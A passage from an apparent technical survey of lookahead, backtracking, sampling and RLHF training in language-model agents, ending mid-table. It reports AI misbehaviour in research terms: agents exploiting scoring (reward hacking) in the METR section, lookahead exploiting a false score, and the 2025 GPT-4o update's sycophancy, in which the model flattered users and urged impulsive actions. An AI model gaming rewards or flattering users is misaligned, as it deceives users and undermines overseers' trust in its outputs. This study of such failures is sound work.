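Lookahead changes how a greedy procedure scores a step, sampling changes how it uses the scores, and backtracking lets it undo a choice. All three usually take more computation, and each can make the result worse.

### Judging a step by its continuation

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, adapt an idea from engineering called model predictive control. A controller of this kind plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first and then plans again. Their method, Predictive-Decoding, does the same with text:

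1. The language model generates K possible continuations of the present prefix, each several steps long.
2. Each continuation gets a weight of e^(p/τ), where p is the probability the model gives to it and τ is an adjustable number called the temperature.
3. The procedure draws one continuation at random in proportion to the weights, keeps only its first step and starts again from there.

Sampling at a lower temperature favors the most probable continuations more strongly. A reward model's score can also replace the probability p. FLARE, a method for agents with long tasks, relies on lookahead.

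Looking ahead can help because a mistake often becomes visible only later. Ma and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate partial plans in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home. The correlation between its ratings and human ratings rose from 0.13 to 0.29 when they also showed it the next three steps. But when they used Llama-3's probabilities to rate solutions to school math problems, looking ahead lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.38.

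The table shows success rates for a single attempt. The last column compares the computation with that of ordinary decoding.

| Task | Model | Ordinary decoding | Predictive-Decoding | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | Llama-3 8B | 71.3% | 78.5% | 22 times |
| MATH (competition math) | Llama-3 8B | 29.7% | 34.0% | 22 times |
| HumanEval (programming) | Llama-3 8B | 44.3% | 57.3% | 26 times |
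| MBPP (programming) | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 38.6% | 34.0% | 26 times |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1 70B | 19.4% | 44.0% | 52 times |

The drop on MBPP was the only drop in four such programming comparisons. Looking further ahead helped most on HumanEval, where accuracy rose from 45.1 percent with one step of lookahead to 57.3 percent with six. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 77.0 to 78.5 percent.

Beam search did about as well on the two math sets but used three times as much computation as Predictive-Decoding. A simple majority vote among eight ordinary solutions reached 80.9 percent on GSM8K with little more than a third of the computation, but only 31.8 percent on MATH. Voting is also hard to use in a task like ALFWorld, where lookahead brought its largest gain, because each action changes the environment and the agent may not be able to start over.

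Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, build lookahead into the scorer. To judge a step, their Global Perspective Process Reward Model reads the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the step itself and the steps after it. It then writes an analysis that ends in a verdict of correct or incorrect. Later steps can show that an odd-looking step was a useful detour. The model put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6 percent of cases without the later steps and 15.7 percent with them.

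Best-of-N already produces complete solutions, so reading the later steps adds little cost. A step-by-step search has to complete every candidate before the model can score it. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writing the solutions, the average accuracies on six sets of math problems were:

| Procedure | Without later steps | With later steps | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 47.8% | 50.0% | 16% |
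| Greedy search, 8 candidates per step | 48.6% | 55.0% | 72% |

The greedy search also took 42 percent longer. The comparison may exaggerate the gain, because the version without later steps appears to be the same model, which was trained to use those steps, run without them.

Greedy search therefore beat best-of-8 by about 5 points, unlike in the experiments by Cinquin and colleagues. But about 70 percent of this lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where greedy search scored 85 percent and best-of-8 scored 63 percent. On MATH, greedy search was 2.6 points worse. The AMC23 result is still informative, because the eight sampled solutions included a correct one for only 82.5 percent of the problems, so even a perfect choice among them would have scored lower than greedy search.

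### How small errors add up

Even a scorer that accounts for the future will have some errors, which can add up over a long output. Rohatgi and colleagues demonstrate this with sequences of the letters a, b and c. The base model picks each letter with probability 1/3, and an output is acceptable if it contains no c. The exact score of a prefix is the chance that the finished output will be acceptable, which is the same whether the last letter is a or b. Sampling each letter in proportion to its base probability times this score produces a and b equally often and never produces c.

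Now suppose the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in a by a factor of 1 + ε. The procedure then picks a with probability

(1 + ε) / (2 + ε) ≈ 1/2 + ε/4

Over H letters, this adds about εH/4 to the expected number of a's. With exact scores, that number has a standard deviation of √H/2. The shift is therefore about ε√H/2 standard deviations, which grows with the square root of the length.

With ε = 0.1 and 100 letters, the shift is about half a standard deviation, and the probability of some events is wrong by up to 19 percentage points. With 10,000 letters, the shift is almost five standard deviations, and the largest error is 98 points. The outputs are then almost entirely different from those the procedure should produce. In this example they are all still acceptable, but they are less varied than they should be. Greedy choice would produce even less variety, since it would write only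 a's.

A score can also arrive too late. In a second example, the score of each prefix reflects every step except the latest. Step-by-step sampling then gets no guidance, so its outputs are no better than the base model's. But the score does show whether the previous step was good, which is useful to a procedure that can backtrack.

### Going back up the tree

The remedy that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, called VGB, is a random walk on the tree of prefixes. The root is the empty prefix, and the leaves are the complete outputs. At each move the walk either stays where it is, with probability 1/2, or goes to a neighboring prefix. It chooses the neighbor in proportion to these weights:

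- **Adding a particular step:** the base probability of that step times the score of the longer prefix
- **Erasing the latest step:** the score of the present prefix

After a fixed number of moves, the procedure returns the output if the walk is at a leaf, and otherwise runs again.

A two-letter version of the example shows how errors cancel. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the scores of complete outputs are exact. When the walk leaves the root, it goes to a 52.4 percent of the time and to b 47.6 percent. But the inflated score of a also makes the walk more likely to go back. When it leaves a, it erases the letter 52.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when it leaves b. In the long run, it spends equal time at each of the four acceptable outputs.

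This works in general because each link between a prefix and its extension has one weight that applies in both directions. The weight is the base model's probability of the longer prefix times that prefix's score. In the long run, the time the walk spends at any point is proportional to the total weight of its links. A complete output has only one link, so the time spent there is proportional to its base probability times its final score. Errors in the intermediate scores change how long the walk takes to settle, but not how often it visits each complete output relative to the others.

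The main theorem assumes that every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the exact average and that the final scores are exact. Under these assumptions, the walk needs about H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come close to the right distribution. A run may end on an unfinished prefix, so the procedure may need about H runs, or about H³ moves in total. A refinement reduces the total to about H², but for H = 1,000 steps that is still about a million moves, compared with 1,000 for sampling without backtracking.

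A second theorem allows errors in the final scores and requires them to be accurate only on average over the outputs the procedure should produce. It guarantees that most of those outputs are not much rarer than they should be, but the number of moves grows as H⁵. Even this condition is hard to check, because a scorer usually learns from the base model's own outputs. If the base model rarely reaches the best region of the tree, a scorer can have a tiny average error on those outputs and still be useless in that region. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably succeed with such a scorer alone.

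In the VGB experiments, the walk stopped at the first complete output, which saves time but leaves some of the bias. In the two-letter example, the first letter would be "a" 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent without backtracking. Even so, with a scorer trained on the three-letter task, VGB came closer to the right distribution than step-by-step sampling did, and its advantage grew as the length increased from 5 to 10.

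VGB was also faster on a task in which each mistake becomes easy to detect one step after it happens. If the scorer misses every mistake until then, sampling without backtracking has a 50% chance of making a mistake in each block of the output, so it would complete eight blocks correctly in about one of every 256 attempts. VGB can erase each mistake soon after making it.

The gains were smaller with an ordinary language model. When a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92.2 to 69.8. VGB and the baseline were about equal on the types of data in the test cases and on how many were distinct. When the model had to write 32-token sentences without the letter e, GPT-4o-mini judged the sentences from VGB more coherent. None of these tasks involves long reasoning, and VGB generally needed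 more computation.

### Sampling instead of maximizing

VGB aims to sample outputs in proportion to their scores rather than find the highest-scoring one, which makes it less sensitive to a single large scoring error. Suppose the base model gives 100 outputs equal probability. Ninety-nine score 1 and are worth 1, while the other scores 2 but is worthless. A procedure that takes the maximum always returns the worthless output. Sampling in proportion to the score returns it 2 times in 101, or about 2 percent.

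More generally, if no score is wrong by more than a factor of 1 + ε, the errors change any output's probability under sampling by at most a factor of (1 + ε)². Maximizing has no such limit, because even a tiny error can move the second-best output into first place. Joo and Klabjan's diverse selection also limits the damage from shared errors, but by keeping different prefixes in the beam.

Sampling gives up some of the benefit of an accurate score. If the output that scores 2 is worth 2, maximizing finds it every time, while sampling finds it only 2 percent of the time. Sampling can still earn more on average, as in the six-step example from Rohatgi and colleagues.

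Many methods adjust this trade-off by sampling in proportion to

base probability × e^(score/β)

This distribution maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. An output that the scorer overrates by 2 becomes about 7 times too likely relative to the others when β = 1, and about 22,000 times too likely when β = 0.2. As β approaches zero, sampling comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring output.

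Sampling also offers little protection against enormous errors in the score. If one output in 10,000 has a false score of 1,000,000 and all the others score 1, sampling in proportion to the score returns a falsely scored output about 99 percent of the time.

### When deeper search makes choices worse

Research on game-playing programs in the early 1980s showed that more lookahead can make decisions worse. The standard method, minimax, simulates all sequences of moves to a fixed depth and scores the resulting positions. It then works backwards, assuming that the player picks the highest score at each turn and the opponent picks the lowest. Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that, on infinitely many game trees, deeper search makes the choice of move increasingly random unless the search reaches the end of the game.

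This happens because repeated maximizing and minimizing can give every move the same score. Suppose each side always has two moves, and each position at the end of the search has an independent 50 percent chance of getting the top score. If the program moves last, the position before its move gets the top score when at least one option has it, so the probability is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. One move earlier, the opponent avoids the top score unless both options have it, so the probability falls to 0.75², or about 0.56. After five rounds of one move by each side, it is 98 percent. Nearly all moves then tie for the top score, and the program must choose among them at random. If the initial chance is below about 38 percent, it falls towards zero instead, which also produces ties.

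*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) compared two kinds of games. In both, the players take turns dividing a board into equal strips and keeping one, until a single square decides the winner. In P-games, each square's value is random and independent. In N-games, it depends on a sum of random numbers, one for each move, so neighboring positions tend to have similar strengths. A program scored each position by its share of winning squares. The table shows how often the program chose a winning move over a losing one in games with seven moves and five options per move.

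| Search depth | P-games | N-games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

In P-games, deeper search moved the program's performance closer to chance until, at depth 6, it could determine the winner exactly. But when each move had only two options, deeper search helped.

Chess resembles N-games in that one move usually changes a position only a little, and in practice deeper search makes chess programs stronger. Nau cites Judea Pearl's finding that, in one class of games, the scorer's error must fall by more than half with each extra level of search to avoid the problem. Pearl also found that the problem disappears if games can end early at random points, because the search then finds some exact results among the estimates.

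Another remedy is to replace minimax. Nau tested a procedure that treats the scores as independent probabilities of winning and combines them by the rules of probability. It avoided the decline in P-games and chose correctly more often than minimax. But in a tournament of 3,200 games, it won only slightly more often.

### Learned values in unfamiliar states

Lookahead can also mislead an agent that has no opponent. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added a search with an exact simulator to agents that had already learned to play Atari games very well. The search scored each simulated path by adding up the real rewards along it and the agent's learned value for the final state. In several games this lowered the agent's score, sometimes to the level of random play, and looking just one step ahead did the most harm.

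Searching one step ahead can lead a trained agent to choose a worse move, as an example from the game Breakout shows. The ball is falling, and the agent has to move left to hit it. The trained agent correctly rates "left" highest when it evaluates the present state directly. But during training it nearly always moved left in such situations, so it rarely saw the states that follow other moves, and its values for those states are too high. A one-step search compares the values of the next states and therefore moves right. The search agreed with the original agent in only 18 percent of states in Breakout and only 2 percent in the game Frostbite.

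In their analysis, the value estimates for the unfamiliar states are noisier, and the maximum over many noisy values is biased upwards. This gives unfamiliar moves an advantage that grows roughly as √(d log A), where d is the search depth and A is the number of actions. Discounting multiplies this advantage by γᵈ, which eventually shrinks faster than the square root grows. A very deep search therefore relies mostly on the simulator's exact rewards, which helps explain why a shallow search can be worse than either a deep search or no search.

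This is consistent with the result from Sun and colleagues that planning further ahead reduces the possible loss, because their bound uses the largest error in any state. A trained agent can have small errors in the states it usually visits and large ones elsewhere. When it chooses directly by its learned action values, it relies mainly on its estimates for the states it usually visits, while search also uses its estimates for states it rarely visits.

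Hallak and colleagues corrected the search by subtracting an estimate of the extra bias from the scores of moves the original agent would not have made. They estimated this bias from how much the value of each move changed after one step of simulation. With this correction, game scores improved steadily with search depth in all the games they tested, and at a depth of 4 they were often more than twice those of the original agent. They multiplied the penalty by a factor chosen by trying several values. The search can also require a lot of computation, since a game with 18 actions has 104,976 possible sequences of four moves.

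Training the agent with search from the start also avoids the mismatch, because the agent learns about the states that the search will visit. After two days of training on the same hardware, the agent scored 2,093 in Asteroids with a search depth of 1 and 17,929 with a depth of 4. The score rose with each added level of depth in three of five games, and rose overall but with a dip in the other two.

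Deeper lookahead is most reliable when each simulation ends in an exact reward or a checked answer. If a simulation ends in another estimate, that estimate has to be more accurate than a direct judgment of the first step, or at least be wrong by similar amounts for all the options. Otherwise the search may favor the options where the scorer is least reliable.

### The same remedies with a false score

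The corrections above all assume that something in the search is reliable, such as the simulator's rewards or the final scores in VGB. Without that, lookahead can make a false score easier to exploit. Suppose that options A, B and C are equally probable under the base model and that each has only one continuation. Their total scores are 5, 12 and 22. Lookahead that picks the highest total would choose C, which is really worth only 2.

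| Procedure | Chance of C | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Full lookahead, highest total | 100% | 2.0 |
| Full lookahead, sampling in proportion to the total | 56% | 5.5 |
| No lookahead, sampling in proportion to the first-step score | 20% | 6.5 |

Sampling limits the damage from the false score. Leaving out lookahead limits it further, because the first steps score only 5, 3 and 2. If VGB uses the same first-step scores but the false total as its final score, its long-run chance of returning C is again 56 percent, because backtracking removes the effect of any early score that disagrees with the final one. That would correct a mistake if the final score were accurate, but here it removes the effect of the low early score that kept C rare.

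## Step-by-step choice in agents with long tasks

An agent that acts in the world often can't start over and keep the best of many attempts. It has to choose an action, see the result and choose again. Wang and colleagues argue that language models do this badly over long tasks because step-by-step reasoning is a form of greedy choice, which they distinguish from planning. They support the claim with three proofs and experiments.

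### The claim and its proofs

The proofs concern a greedy rule whose scores need not estimate the optimal value or include any later reward. The first proposition is that the loss from such a rule has no upper limit. Suppose the rule scores action a higher than action b in some state. The proof then builds a task around that state:

1. The agent chooses a or b, and neither brings an immediate reward.
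2. After a, the only available action earns 0.
3. After b, the only available action earns M.

The greedy agent takes a and earns nothing, while the best plan earns M, which can be as large as one likes.

The second proposition is that a wider beam doesn't solve the problem. For a beam of width K, the proof adds K + 1 decoy actions that score 1 and lead to nothing. The good action scores 0 and leads to M. After the first step, decoys fill all K places, so the good action is dropped.

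The third proposition is that even a little lookahead can be enough to choose the best action. An agent that simulates one step beyond each candidate action finds that a leads to a reward of 0 and b to a reward of M, so it takes b and earns the maximum reward.

Lookahead has a similar weakness, however, when the reward comes later still. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues consider an agent that adds up the next k rewards and ignores everything after them. They construct tasks of H steps in which this agent loses at least

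R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where R is the largest possible reward for one step and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. These tasks repeat a choice whose payoff always arrives one step too late for the agent to see. With 21 steps, rewards of up to 9 and k = 4, the loss is 9 × 4 = 36.

In all these proofs, the scores are fixed first and the task is then chosen to make them misleading. The proofs show that no fixed scoring rule is safe in every possible task, but not that a trained model's scores are misleading in the tasks people give it. Greedy choice would take b if b's score were its optimal value, M. The propositions are therefore about scores that leave out future reward, and an agent that chooses one step at a time need not use such scores.

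### How FLARE chooses an action

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation), a version of MCTS that, like Predictive-Decoding, plans again after every step. Each decision works as follows:

1. A language model proposes up to eight actions for each new state that the search reaches.
2. The search runs 16 simulations, each up to three steps long, and divides them between promising and neglected actions.
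3. A language model compares the simulated trajectories and scores each one as a whole. If a trajectory closely resembles an earlier one, FLARE reuses the earlier score.
4. The agent takes the action whose trajectories have the highest average score.

The main experiments use knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. To find the river that flows through the capital of Australia, an agent can follow a link from Australia to Canberra and another from Canberra to the Molonglo River. Because the question asks for a river, a link from Australia to a list of its longest rivers may look more relevant at first, but it is a myopic trap that leads away from the answer.

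Four procedures chose the links: single-step choice, beam search, lookahead and FLARE. Single-step choice took the link with the highest score, beam search kept eight prefixes, and lookahead simulated two steps and added up their scores. CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA are sets of questions.

| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
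| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after the first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |
| Accuracy on CWQ | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| Accuracy on WebQSP | 78.2% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy on GrailQA | 76.5% | 79.0% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

The accuracies are averages over four language models in two agent frameworks. In five of six comparisons, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did better with FLARE than the much stronger GPT-4o did with single-step choice. The first step seems to matter most, since the differences between procedures largely disappeared when Wang and colleagues forced each one to start with a correct action.

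### What the graph experiments can't settle

The trap rates depend partly on how Wang and colleagues chose the traps. They counted an action as a trap only if it was among the top-scored actions and led to a much worse position than some alternative. A procedure that picks the top-scored action will fall into many of these traps, so the 55.6 percent rate does not show how often an agent would meet a trap in ordinary work.

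The trap rates are also hard to reconcile with the accuracies. Choosing a trap counts as an error, so beam search made an error in at least 71.9 percent of cases. If it recovered from only 11.4 percent of its errors, it could have answered at most about 36 percent of the questions correctly (1 − 0.719 × 0.886), but its reported accuracies are between 63 and 82 percent. Either the trap rates come from a harder set of questions, or the models often answered correctly without following a correct path, for example from memory.

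The tasks were also short. WebQSP questions mainly take one or two steps and CWQ questions typically two to four, so a three-step simulation often reaches the end. The agents also had an exact model of what each action would do, and their part of the graph always contained a path to an answer. Wang and colleagues chose this setup to separate the effect of the decision rule from uncertainty about the environment, but it favors lookahead, which depends on accurate simulations.

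The cleanest comparison is between the single-step procedure and lookahead, because both use the same step scores. Lookahead raised accuracy on CWQ by 6.7 points. FLARE added another 5.3 points, but it searches more widely and replaces the step scores with a language model's comparison of whole trajectories, so some of the gain may come from the better scorer. Testing a simpler method, such as best-of-N, with the same scorer would help separate the scorer's effect from the search's.

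The experiments also assume that step-by-step reasoning is greedy, since the single-step procedure is designed to take the top-scored action. A language model that reasons before it acts can consider two actions ahead of time, even though it outputs them one at a time. For example, it can write that it needs the capital first and the river second, and then choose the link to the capital. The models in the study, from the Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o families, date from 2024, before training for long reasoning became common.

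### A trained policy that nearly matches the search

Wang and colleagues also tested FLARE on 200 tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household, where some plausible actions make the goal unreachable. The basic agent was ReAct, a framework in which a language model alternates between a short piece of reasoning and a single action.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 61.3% |
| ReAct with beam search | 66.7% |
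| ReAct with MCTS, without replanning after each step | 73.5% |
| Reasoning policy trained by reinforcement learning | 77.4% |
| ReAct with FLARE | 77.8% |

The last two methods differ by less than one task in 200, while the sampling error of each figure is about 3 percentage points. The trained policy matched FLARE without building a search tree.

Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as planning offline, because training stores the results of long-range decisions in the model's parameters. They consider this inferior to FLARE because the agent cannot explicitly revise its early choices while it works. But as Bellman's equation suggests, if training makes a model prefer actions that lead to success many steps later, its single-step preferences already account for some later consequences. Training also does most of the computation in advance, whereas FLARE runs up to 16 simulations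 for every action. However, FLARE needs no training for the particular environment, and a trained policy may do worse in an unfamiliar one.

### Agents that stop exploring too early

An agent can also be greedy by staying with the best option it has found so far. Suppose one button always pays 0.5. An untried button has a 20 percent chance of always paying 1, and otherwise always pays nothing. An agent with 50 presses earns 25 from the first button. If it tries the second button once and then uses the better of the two, it earns on average

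0.2 + 0.2 × 49 + 0.8 × 24.5 = 29.6

An agent that considers only the next reward compares 0.2 with 0.5 and never tries the second button. Exploring resembles plan B, because the agent accepts a smaller reward now to make a larger one possible later.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on games of this kind, with noisy payoffs and 50 presses. With ten buttons and written reasoning, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40 percent of the buttons on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65 percent. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25 percent. The models rarely tried anything new after the first ten presses. They earned more than random choice but less than a standard rule that gives neglected options a bonus, much as MCTS does.

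The models' written reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time, but when it was correct, they still chose the greedy action 64 percent of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap". It is more direct evidence of a difference between reasoning and acting than the graph experiments provide, because here the models made their own choices. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning narrowed the gap and increased exploration, though their strategies were still not optimal.

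Similar problems appeared in other settings. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models did worse than simple explore-then-exploit programs on every task and with every budget. When searching for the highest point of a hidden landscape, they often settled on a nearby peak and spent most of their remaining attempts around it. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent could delegate work to either of two others in each of 50 rounds. It usually settled on one of them, often the worse one, within the first few rounds and never reconsidered.

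But some agents explore too little for reasons other than short-sightedness. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed budget of noisy simulated laboratory measurements. Three models used most of it to retest candidates they had already measured. A list of untried candidates reduced the repetition, and with real protein data it led two of the models to much better final choices. These models had run short of ideas for what to test, which lookahead would not solve. In one setting, a fourth model made the opposite mistake and trusted single readings, which exposes it to the optimizer's curse. All five models ended that setting with a worse choice than a basic scripted strategy.

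Training can also reduce exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents explore simulated environments without a task and measured the share of important places, objects and states they discovered. The average for Qwen3-4B fell from 28.5 to 18.8 percent after reinforcement learning on tasks. This is compatible with the result from Schmied and colleagues, because training seems to develop the kind of foresight that it rewards. In their games, trying new buttons could increase the reward, while an agent trained only to complete tasks may get no reward for exploring.

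### Writing the whole plan first

If choosing one action at a time makes an agent short-sighted, writing the whole plan in advance might help. Zhang (2026) compared the two approaches in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, using questions that required several calls to external data sources. One kind of agent wrote a complete plan and changed it only when necessary. The other chose each call after seeing the result of the previous one.

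Agents that chose step by step and agents that wrote a full plan first were about equally accurate, whether the questions needed few or many steps and whether or not the tools were reliable. Planning first took a third to a half as many tokens, but it didn't correct any short-sightedness that was lowering the step-by-step agents' accuracy. The study doesn't test search, because the planning agents wrote only one plan instead of simulating several and comparing them.

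### How long a task agents can finish

A broader test is how much work agents can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

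The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they cannot easily be split into independent pieces. A typical long task is to debug a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. METR connects each model to software that gives it tools and manages its actions. One option is ReAct, the step-by-step framework that Wang and colleagues used as their baseline.

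Horizons grew quickly during 2026. Cotra (2026) reports horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

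The exact figures are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its earlier set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks. A forum analysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions. It also found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the true value behind a 40-hour estimate could be from 17 to 92 hours.

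Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in length.

Everyday work may also be harder than the test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons at 80 percent success with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Estimates of METR's time horizon, calculated from general benchmark scores, were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

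Even the shorter horizons are hard to reconcile with the claim that agents choosing one step at a time cannot handle long tasks. Suppose an agent completes a 200-action task half the time. If every action carries the same risk, the agent can make an error it never repairs on at most about 1 in 290 actions. The single-step agents in the graph experiments typically made their first error within two steps and recovered only 5.4 percent of the time, so an agent like that would almost never finish the task.

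The results show that some combination of training, reasoning before each action and recovery from mistakes can be enough for long tasks, without an explicit search over plans. They don't show that current models plan the way FLARE does. In software, an agent can run a test, see that something is broken and go back to an earlier version, so it may succeed by repairing mistakes instead of foreseeing them. Some of the frameworks METR uses may also organize the work in ways that help.

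Agents do worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work, so models may have learned less about which early choices lead to good results. But scoring an argument takes little planning, so at least some of this weakness must have another cause.

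An agent that can work towards a distant reward may also find a multi-step reward hack like option C. Before calculating a horizon, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for runs where the agent may have exploited the scoring. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores where necessary.

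## Training on approval of the next reply

Developers can reward a software agent based on whether its finished program works, but they rarely have such a test for a chat assistant. Instead, they ask people or other models to rate its replies, usually one at a time. Training then makes the assistant more likely to write replies that get high ratings, even when a lower-rated reply would have led to a better result a few turns later.

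### How a sincere rating favors a guess

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works as follows:

1. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
2. A reward model learns a score r for each reply, so that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).
3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write replies with higher scores, with the usual KL penalty.

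The score is for a single reply, so later turns cannot change it. Across a conversation, this is myopic training, with a discount factor of γ = 0 between turns.

Suppose a user asks for a speech for a colleague's retirement party. The assistant can write a polished speech immediately, guessing that it should be funny and last ten minutes, or it can first ask about the tone and length. If 80 percent of raters prefer the finished speech, its score will be higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies each reply's initial probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). A model that starts out equally likely to do either will therefore write the speech without asking 80 percent of the time if β = 1 and 99.9 percent of the time if β = 0.2.

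Now suppose that the guess suits the user 40 percent of the time. A speech that suits the user is worth 10. Otherwise, the user spends several turns on corrections and ends up with a speech worth 5. Guessing is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 on average. If the speech suits the user 90 percent of the time after a question, and answering the question reduces the value by 0.5, asking is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 − 0.5 = 9 on average. The question is therefore like option B. The raters were sincere, since a speech is more useful than a question if the conversation ends there, and the model did what it was trained to do. Raters who took the next turn into account might have preferred the question.

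### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Training on approval of single replies can also reward flattery. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honest advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

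The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including changes to memory and fresher data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changing the weights of reward signals can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one, even if the individual scores stay the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 6 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 4 and 9. With weights of 80 and 20 percent, the honest reply scores higher, 5.8 to 5.0, but with weights of 60 and 40 percent, the flattering reply does, 6.0 to 5.6.

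The update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway. The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the model had been trained to earn.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later decided to add sycophancy tests to the release process, rely more on hands-on testing and introduce an optional early trial for users. It also committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when user trials look good. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and describes no experiment that separates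 the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

Later research supports part of the explanation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that optimization makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief exactly when the average of e^(score/β) is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. For weak optimization, it is enough to compare the average scores. They took prompts in which the user states or implies a mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Increasing N in best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

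Raters can cause this tilt without wanting to flatter, for example because they share the user's mistake. But a majority preference for agreement isn't enough to cause it. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the gap in average scores equals the average log-odds that they prefer agreement. Suppose they choose agreement 60 percent of the time in nine pairs of replies, and 1 percent of the time in a tenth pair where the mistake is blatant. The log-odds are about 0.41 in each of the first nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and weak optimization favors correction.

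### Rewarding a reply by simulated later turns

One remedy is to let the rest of the conversation determine a reply's reward. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this with a second language model that plays the user. The simulated user knows the goal but reveals little of it at first. After each reply, the two models continue the conversation for up to two more turns, in three separate simulations. The reward is the average over these simulations of

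task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + engagement

where λ sets the penalty for length and another language model rates the engagement. This reward is a policy value, because it depends on how the model itself and the simulated user continue.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user did not want, and the final program is wrong. The trained model first asks about such choices, and its program passes every test. A language model that judged only the helpfulness of the first replies rated the untrained model's guess higher, but the reward with two simulated turns was much higher for the trained model's questions.

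Wu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and compared it with the untrained model, with and without an instruction to ask questions. The last column shows the version that learned from comparisons between its own replies during training.

| Measure | Untrained | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
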